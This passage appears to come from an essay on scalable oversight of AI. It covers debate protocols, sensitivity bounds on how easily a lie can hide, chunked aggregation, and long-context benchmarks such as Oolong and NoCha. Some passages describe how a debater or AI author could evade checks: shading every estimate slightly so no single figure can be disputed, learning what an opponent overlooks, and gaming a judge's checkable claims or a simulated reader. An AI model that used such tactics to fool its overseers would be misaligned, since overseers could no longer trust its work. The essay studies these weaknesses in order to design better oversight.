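The proof shows that a good enough strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing it uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. Lechner and colleagues raise this as a general problem with the theory of debate, since the existence of a winning strategy doesn't mean a debater can find it.

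### Measuring how easily a lie can hide

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same kind of claims as prover-estimator debate, with a simpler procedure and a guarantee for each question. It depends on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how well a lie can be hidden among the parts of an argument.

Suppose Alice has said which parts of her claim are true. Some sets of her answers would overturn the claim if every answer in the set were wrong. Suppose we choose one of these sets at random, with probabilities that spread the errors as evenly as possible over the parts. The sensitivity, ρ, is one divided by the highest probability of error on any part. If ρ is 50, a liar can reach a false conclusion while lying about each part with a probability of at most 2%.

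In the earlier example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. The chance that one random check finds a lie is the smallest share of papers that Alice must have misreported, divided by the share that she says support the claim. If she says two thirds, that is

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

The sensitivity is therefore 4.

If she says 50 papers out of 99, the chance is one in 50 and the sensitivity is 50. Between these cases, it falls quickly as Alice's majority grows:

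| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under a rule that everyone has accepted, such as a majority vote.
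2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, using odds from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer on that part in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the part that is left.

If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers must form a set that overturns it. Bob picks a part at random, with odds that give every such set at least a 1/ρ chance of containing it, so each round has at least that chance of landing on another false answer. Over d rounds, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least one in 64, and about 190 repeated debates would catch her 95% of the time. If each split had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 parts.

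Bob only has to understand how the parts support the claim, which is much easier than searching for the false part, as an ordinary opponent must. The judge therefore relies on random checks that found no lie, and can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### One pair in 2,016

The claim that the construction plan has no clashes is a logical AND, because a clash between any two sections makes it false. Li and colleagues show that an AND of n parts, all said to be true, has a sensitivity of n. The plan has 2,016 pairs of sections, so the sensitivity of the claim is 2,016. If there is only one clash, an opponent who can't locate it and picks a pair at random has a one-in-2,016 chance of finding it.

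Picking pairs at random is an inefficient way to find the clash, because many pairs come up more than once. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 6,040 picks, or about 1,000 hours at ten minutes a pair. Checking each pair once takes 336 hours.

Splitting the claim in stages doesn't help. The defender could divide the pairs in half, then divide the chosen half again, and so on until one pair is left. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but this takes 11 splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2^11, or 2,048.

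A weaker claim is easier to check. Suppose the defender needs to show only that no more than 20 pairs clash, and says that none do. If more than 20 do, at least 21 pairs clash, so the sensitivity is 2,016/21 = 96. About 290 random checks, or 48 hours of reading, would then catch the false claim 95% of the time. That might be good enough for minor slips in a novel, but not for the crane, because one clash is enough to stop work at a site.

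Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile calculations more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would protect the verdict from a judge who misreads a pair, but it would not make the clash easier to find, because only one of the 2,016 pairs contains it.

### Why a cleverer protocol doesn't help

Li and colleagues also prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, no method can reliably check the claim with fewer than about ρ^d queries to human judgment. This lower bound holds even when the judge has an honest Bob to help and can see how the whole argument splits into parts.

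The plan shows why. If a checker asks about 100 of the 2,016 pairs, chosen by any method, then when the plan is sound, some pair has at most a 100/2,016 chance, or about 5%, of being asked about. If that pair is changed so that it clashes, the checker gets the same answers and reaches the same verdict unless it asks about that pair. To be right 95% of the time on both the sound plan and the faulty one, a checker needs to ask about at least 1,815 pairs, or 90% of them.

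The bound includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's questions to one, but the debaters' work still grows with the size of the full argument. That may be acceptable if an AI opponent can predict human answers with little compute.

Li and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn anything about a pair is to ask about it. This is too pessimistic for a real plan. An opponent who reads in section 7 that the builder has only one crane can look for other mentions of a crane and skip most of the 2,016 pairs. Knowing what plans are like makes an opponent more useful than random checks. The bound applies to clashes that such knowledge doesn't help to find.

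Brown-Cohen and colleagues' February 2026 theorems assume the other extreme, an all-powerful opponent, which lets the judge settle the booking dispute by reading 18 bits. They list as an open problem whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power. Real opponents fall somewhere between these extremes. Li and colleagues suggest that protocols might do better if they didn't treat human judgment purely as a black box, but they doubt that the strongest known methods for this would work, because those would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgment.

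### When reading every pair is better

A sweep that puts every pair of sections in front of some reader doesn't depend on anyone guessing where to look. Nine designed splits of the plan cover every pair in 48 hours. The only remaining risk is that the reader who gets both bookings misses the clash between them, and an overseer can estimate that risk by planting clashes.

At the same pace, an opponent takes 5 hours 20 minutes to read the plan, so it could read it nine times in the same 48 hours. Suppose the sweep's readers notice 90% of the clashes in front of them. If the opponent's readings succeed or fail independently, it needs only a 23% chance of finding the clash in each reading to do as well (1 − 0.77⁹ is about 0.9). The comparison favours the opponent even more with AI models, because rereading the same text is cheap. At the prices Wan and Chen paid, an AI opponent could read the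 plan about 250 times for the input cost of the nine splits, although its reasoning would cost extra.

However, the opponent's readings are probably not independent. If it misses the clash because section 52 calls the crane "the lifting plant", it will probably still miss it on the hundredth reading. The sweep puts the two sections side by side, which removes one reason for missing the clash, though the different names could still mislead its readers. Exhaustive coverage therefore has the advantage when the opponent tends to repeat its mistakes, when nobody knows its detection rate, or when the author may have learned what it overlooks.

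The advantage of a sweep disappears as artifacts get longer and flaws involve more passages, because the sweep then needs many times more readings. A sweep also doesn't help with an obfuscated error if nobody can recognise the false step when they see it.

Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power to check every step of an argument, the debaters can write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge look for errors. For pairs of sections, an overseer could make the opponent check every pair itself and record a verdict and a short reason for each. The human judge would still read only the pairs that the opponent disputes and a few that it passed, including some with planted clashes. If the opponent raised no objection, the judge would at least know which pairs the opponent had examined and how often it had missed a planted clash.

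## Qualities spread across the whole artifact

The construction plan could be free of clashes and still finish late because every stage runs half a day over. No two sections can show this delay, because it builds up across the whole plan.

Some properties of this kind, such as a total budget, the proportion of untested modules in a codebase or the most frequent label in a set of records, can be calculated by an agreed method. Qualities such as the pacing of a novel or how well a software architecture will age are much harder to oversee because there is no agreed method for judging them.

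### Budgets and shares

Suppose the plan has a budget limit of $9.6 million, or $150,000 a section on average, and every section costs $153,000. The total is $9,792,000, which is $192,000 over the limit. An opponent who quotes sections 7 and 52 can show that together they exceed their share of the limit by $6,000, but the judge still doesn't know whether the other 62 sections cost less and make up for it.

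Fixed partitioning handles this easily. Each of the eight readers adds up eight sections and reports $1,224,000, and the aggregator adds the eight reports. Small random mistakes mostly cancel. If each section's figure is typically off by $1,000 in either direction, the total is typically off by about $8,000 (1,000 × √64). Mistakes in the same direction, such as every reader leaving out sales tax, don't cancel.

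Two excerpts are even weaker evidence of how common a quality is across an artifact. An opponent can quote two untested modules from a codebase of 500 whether 2 or 450 of the modules are untested. Chunk readers can find the share by counting, and a judge who needs only a rough answer can pick modules at random. If 30% are untested, a random sample of 100 gives an estimate within nine percentage points of that figure 95% of the time, which is enough to tell 30% from 5% but not from 28%.

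To find the most common kind of defect in a codebase, each reader should send the aggregator a count of every kind in its chunk. Suppose each of three readers finds four timing errors and five errors of a kind that the other two don't find. If each reports only the most common kind in its chunk, their reports will omit the timing errors, although there are 12 of them and only five of any other kind. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained to split long texts among copies of itself. When the task was to find the most common words in a list, the model combined its partial results in a way that lost information, and its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000.

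If one reader finds 40 suppliers and another finds 35, the plan may depend on anywhere from 40 to 75 suppliers, because the lists may overlap. Instead of having readers send all the names, *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a record with a fixed size of 2,048 slots. A formula turns each name into a slot and a rank, and each slot keeps its highest rank. Repeating a name changes nothing, because it produces the same slot and rank. To merge two records, the aggregator keeps the higher rank in each slot, and the ranks give an estimate of the number of distinct names. The average error was 1.6% in a test with a million records, and merging records from up to 256 segments gave exactly the same result as a single pass. However, a machine that the plan calls by two names still counts twice unless the readers recognise it.

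### Counting without splitting

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models count when they read everything themselves. OOLONG-synth, one of the benchmark's two parts, strings together short entries from ten existing collections, such as spam and non-spam text messages. Each entry has a date and a user number but no label. The model may have to name the most frequent label, count a user's entries with a certain label, or say whether a label became more common after some date. The texts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

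OOLONG-real uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled. In both parts of OOLONG, a numerical answer that is off by k scores 0.75 to the power of k, so an error of ten scores about 0.06.

When the benchmark came out, no model scored above 50 out of 100 at 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues have since added newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2:

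| Model | Synth, 8,000 tokens | Synth, 128,000 tokens | Real, 55,000 tokens | Real, 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

These models are all at least several months older than the best available in late 2026, which may do better. Some of the low scores also come from missing answers. On OOLONG-synth at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room to reason on 45% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them.

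The four models Bertsch and colleagues tested struggled mostly with finding the relevant entries and adding them up, more than with labelling them. Putting the correct labels into the text raised their scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Ordinary code can find and add up the entries perfectly once each has a label.

Systems that divide the text do much better. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, had a lead model write a program that sent each entry, or small group of entries, to a separate agent. On 199 OOLONG-synth questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens, the system scored 81.4% with GPT-5, against 59.2% for GPT-5 given the whole text and 71.8% for a coding agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it scored 89.8%. With GPT-5, accuracy was highest on questions about labels, users and comparisons, at 87 to 89%, and was 69% on numerical answers. A few wrong labels change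 an exact count but rarely change which label is most frequent.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, found a smaller advantage for Volt, their company's coding agent. Volt has a small model classify each entry separately, then adds up the results with code. It averaged 74.8 on one OOLONG-synth collection, compared with 70.3 for Anthropic's agent Claude Code using the same models. Claude Opus 4.6 reading the text unaided scored below 20 on the longest inputs. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the public data and gave the count from memory, so Ehrlich and Blackman excluded those questions.

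Counting is harder to divide among readers when the items aren't separate in the text. In a *Critical Role* transcript, players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it an hour later, or agree that it never happened. Readers of separate chunks could count it twice. Under Sandlund's rule for items that straddle a cut, the reader whose range contains the start of an item keeps reading until the item ends. That doesn't help with a spell that comes up again 20 pages later.

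Search is not an adequate substitute for reading everything. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when Bertsch and colleagues gave it a search tool and the ability to run code instead of the full transcripts. Adaptive splitting has worked better. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on transcripts of about 175,000 tokens. It scored 20.7 when it read them directly, 33.3 as a recursive language model, and 49.5 after training on artificial tasks. The researchers designed those tasks to resemble the benchmark's, so the last score may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of counting.

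### A full tally from the defender

A debate can settle the budget question too, if the defender commits to a figure for every section before the opponent speaks. Suppose the defender lists 64 figures, and a spreadsheet confirms that they add up to the claimed total of $9,590,000. The true total is $202,000 higher. Each section really costs $153,000 and no figure can be below zero, so at least two figures must be too low. The opponent names section 23, which the defender listed at $40,000. The judge opens it, finds $153,000 and rejects the plan after five minutes of reading.

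The defender has to commit to all 64 figures first because it could otherwise move the shortfall between sections. If challenged on section 23, it could admit to $153,000 and say that section 24 is cheaper than the opponent thinks. Once the figures are fixed, one false entry is enough for the defender to lose, as in cross-examination.

The opponent has to compare every figure with the plan, but each comparison is easy. An opponent who couldn't tell which entries were false and picked one of the 64 at random would catch a defender with two false entries only 3% of the time. Fractional block sensitivity measures this weakness. The chunk readers find the overrun without an opponent, but somebody the judge trusts has to spend 5 hours 20 minutes reading.

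Estimates are harder to dispute than prices. Suppose the figures are forecasts of labour costs and the defender lowers each one by about 2%. Every figure is defensible, so the opponent can't name a false one, yet the total is $202,000 too low. The judge could have an independent estimator price ten sections picked at random. If the defender's figures were as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all ten would be too low is 1 in 1,024. The selection has to be random because an opponent could probably find ten low estimates even in an honest tally.

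The total can also be wrong even when every entry is right. Sections 12 and 40 may both include the same $60,000 scaffolding hire, or the plan may leave out insurance. The opponent can show the duplicate by citing both sections. If the opponent claims the plan left something out, the defender can answer by citing the section that covers it.

### Pacing, tone and architecture

Suppose 40 readers each score one chapter of a novel for pace, and the aggregator averages their scores. If someone shuffles the chapters, each reader sees the same text and gives the same score, so the average doesn't change even though the novel's pacing is ruined. No average of separate chapter scores can measure a quality that depends on the order of the chapters. A quiet chapter may bore a reader after five like it but come as a relief after a battle.

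Tone has the same problem. A joke at a funeral may be a lapse, or the previous ten chapters may have been building up to it, and someone who reads only the funeral chapter can't tell which.

For software architecture, the missing information may not be in the artifact. Suppose 40 modules each read customer records directly from one database. Each module is correct and easy to understand. If the company later splits the database in two, somebody has to rewrite all 40. If it never does, the direct approach was simpler and took less work than the alternatives. A reviewer who reads every line still has to guess which changes the company will want.

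Excerpts chosen by opposing sides don't settle questions about qualities spread across a whole artifact, such as whether a novel drags. If 10% of a 300-page novel drags, it has 30 dull pages, so an opponent can always quote two dull passages, even if most readers love the book. The defender can quote two gripping ones just as easily. If each passage is 1,000 words and the novel is 100,000, the judge has seen 4% of the text, all chosen for being extreme. The excerpts help the judge understand what the opponent means by "drags", but they don't show how much of the book does.

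The defender can't commit to a tally, because there is no accepted rule for turning facts about single chapters into a verdict on the whole novel. In the budget dispute, everyone accepts addition as the rule. A defender who scored 40 chapters and called the average the novel's pace would have to defend averaging as well as the scores, and the opponent could accept every score and still reject averaging. Judging pace also differs from the masked-character task, which has a definite answer to check against even though its clues are scattered through a whole script.

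### Tests on whole novels

Researchers have tested whether a model understands what happens in a whole novel and whether it can predict how readers will rate one.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tests understanding with a set of claims called NoCha. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels published in 2023 and 2024. Both claims in a pair concern the same event or character, but one contains a false detail. The model gets the full book and one claim at a time, and earns credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A model that calls every claim true scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. Because the novels are recent, the model is unlikely to know their plots from training.

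This design suits claims that have a right answer. A model could judge all 1,001 pairs correctly without being able to tell whether any of the novels is good.

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared chunk-based and whole-book assessment directly. They collected 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens, along with readers' ratings from the review site Goodreads. On a test set of 150 books, models scored each novel in one of four ways:

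| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one pass (only books that fit in 128,000 tokens) | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Average of chapter scores | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| One assessment, revised after each chapter | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Assessment of a summary with sample passages | 13.4 | 14.4 |

The figures are Kendall correlations with the readers' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Each is the percentage of book pairs that the model ranks in the same order as readers, minus the percentage it ranks in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, a figure of 15.2 means that the model agreed with readers on about 58% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%.

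Chapter scores did best, but the differences are small. With 150 books, random scores would typically produce a correlation about 5.5 points away from zero, so 15.2 and 13.4 are indistinguishable. The one-pass figures are also hard to compare with the rest because they cover fewer books. Each chapter judge had a summary of the earlier chapters, much as chunk readers might have shared notes, so the judges weren't fully isolated.

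The result is consistent with the argument about shuffled chapters if readers' ratings partly reflect qualities that add up across chapters, such as good sentences and likeable characters. It doesn't show that averaging captures pacing.

Yang and Jin's own model, NovelCritique, reached 27.7, or about 64% of pairs, after training on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. It judges a novel from a summary, some sample passages and details such as genre and premise, without reading the whole book. It may have learned what readers tend to like in each genre rather than how to judge a particular book.

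### When a model reads everything

The general models in that comparison date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the models of late 2026, most of which can process a whole novel at once. A single reader who sees all the chapters in order avoids the problem with averages, which makes a sound judgment of pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Strong models still miss things when they read long material in full. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark from the firm Wisedocs in which models must bring together findings from many documents in long, fragmented medical records. In its *MLCR-AA* results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra gets 41.7%. Like novels, medical records require a reader to combine details from far apart.

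Even if a model judges novels well, a person who hasn't read the book can't confirm a particular verdict. The model can quote passages to explain its verdict, but those passages are open to the same objection as an opponent's excerpts.

An overseer can still test the model on damaged books, for example by taking novels that readers consider well paced, rearranging the chapters or cutting every quiet scene, and checking whether the model's rating falls. The model would have to be unaware of the changes, and the books would have to be too recent for it to remember. This test covers only the kinds of damage the overseer thinks of, and a real novel's pacing may fail in subtler ways. The overseer can also read a few short works in full and see how often the model agrees, though a model that judges short stories well may not judge novels well.

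### Checkable claims and consequences

Debaters can make a quality easier to judge by replacing it with claims that someone can check. If the opponent thinks a novel drags, they could claim that nothing changes for any main character between chapters 12 and 20. The defender can refute that by citing one change, and the judge reads one passage. For the architecture, the opponent could claim that adding a second database would mean editing 40 modules, and list them. The debaters can then argue about the list, as they did with the budget.

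This leaves out the step from the claims back to the quality. Nine chapters in which nothing changes may be the best part of a novel about waiting. The list of claims also tends to include whatever is easy to count. Yang and Jin grouped more than 1,000 aspects that readers mentioned into eight headings, including plot, characters, themes and emotional impact, and a count of plot events covers very little of that. An AI author that learned which claims the judge checks could add a minor change to every chapter without making the novel any less dull.

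An overseer can also judge an artifact by how it performs in use. It can give a novel to readers and ask how they liked it. To judge a software architecture, it could have AI agents make 20 plausible changes to a copy of the codebase, then record how many modules each change touches and how many tests it breaks. This doesn't require agreement on what makes an architecture good, and the results are hard for the author to dispute.

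Trials of this kind take time and cover only some of the consequences. The 20 changes are guesses about the future, so they may not include the one that causes trouble in five years. Some artifacts, such as a construction plan, are expensive to test on a real site. Readers' ratings measure enjoyment more than quality, and they come from people who chose to rate the book. Yang and Jin found that readers with moderate opinions were less likely to write reviews, and had to correct for this when training their model.

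Simulated readers are quicker and cheaper, but their errors carry over into the verdict. NovelCritique is in effect a simulated reader, and it disagrees with real readers on more than a third of pairs of books. An AI author trained to score well with it would have a strong incentive to write books that it prefers and real readers don't.
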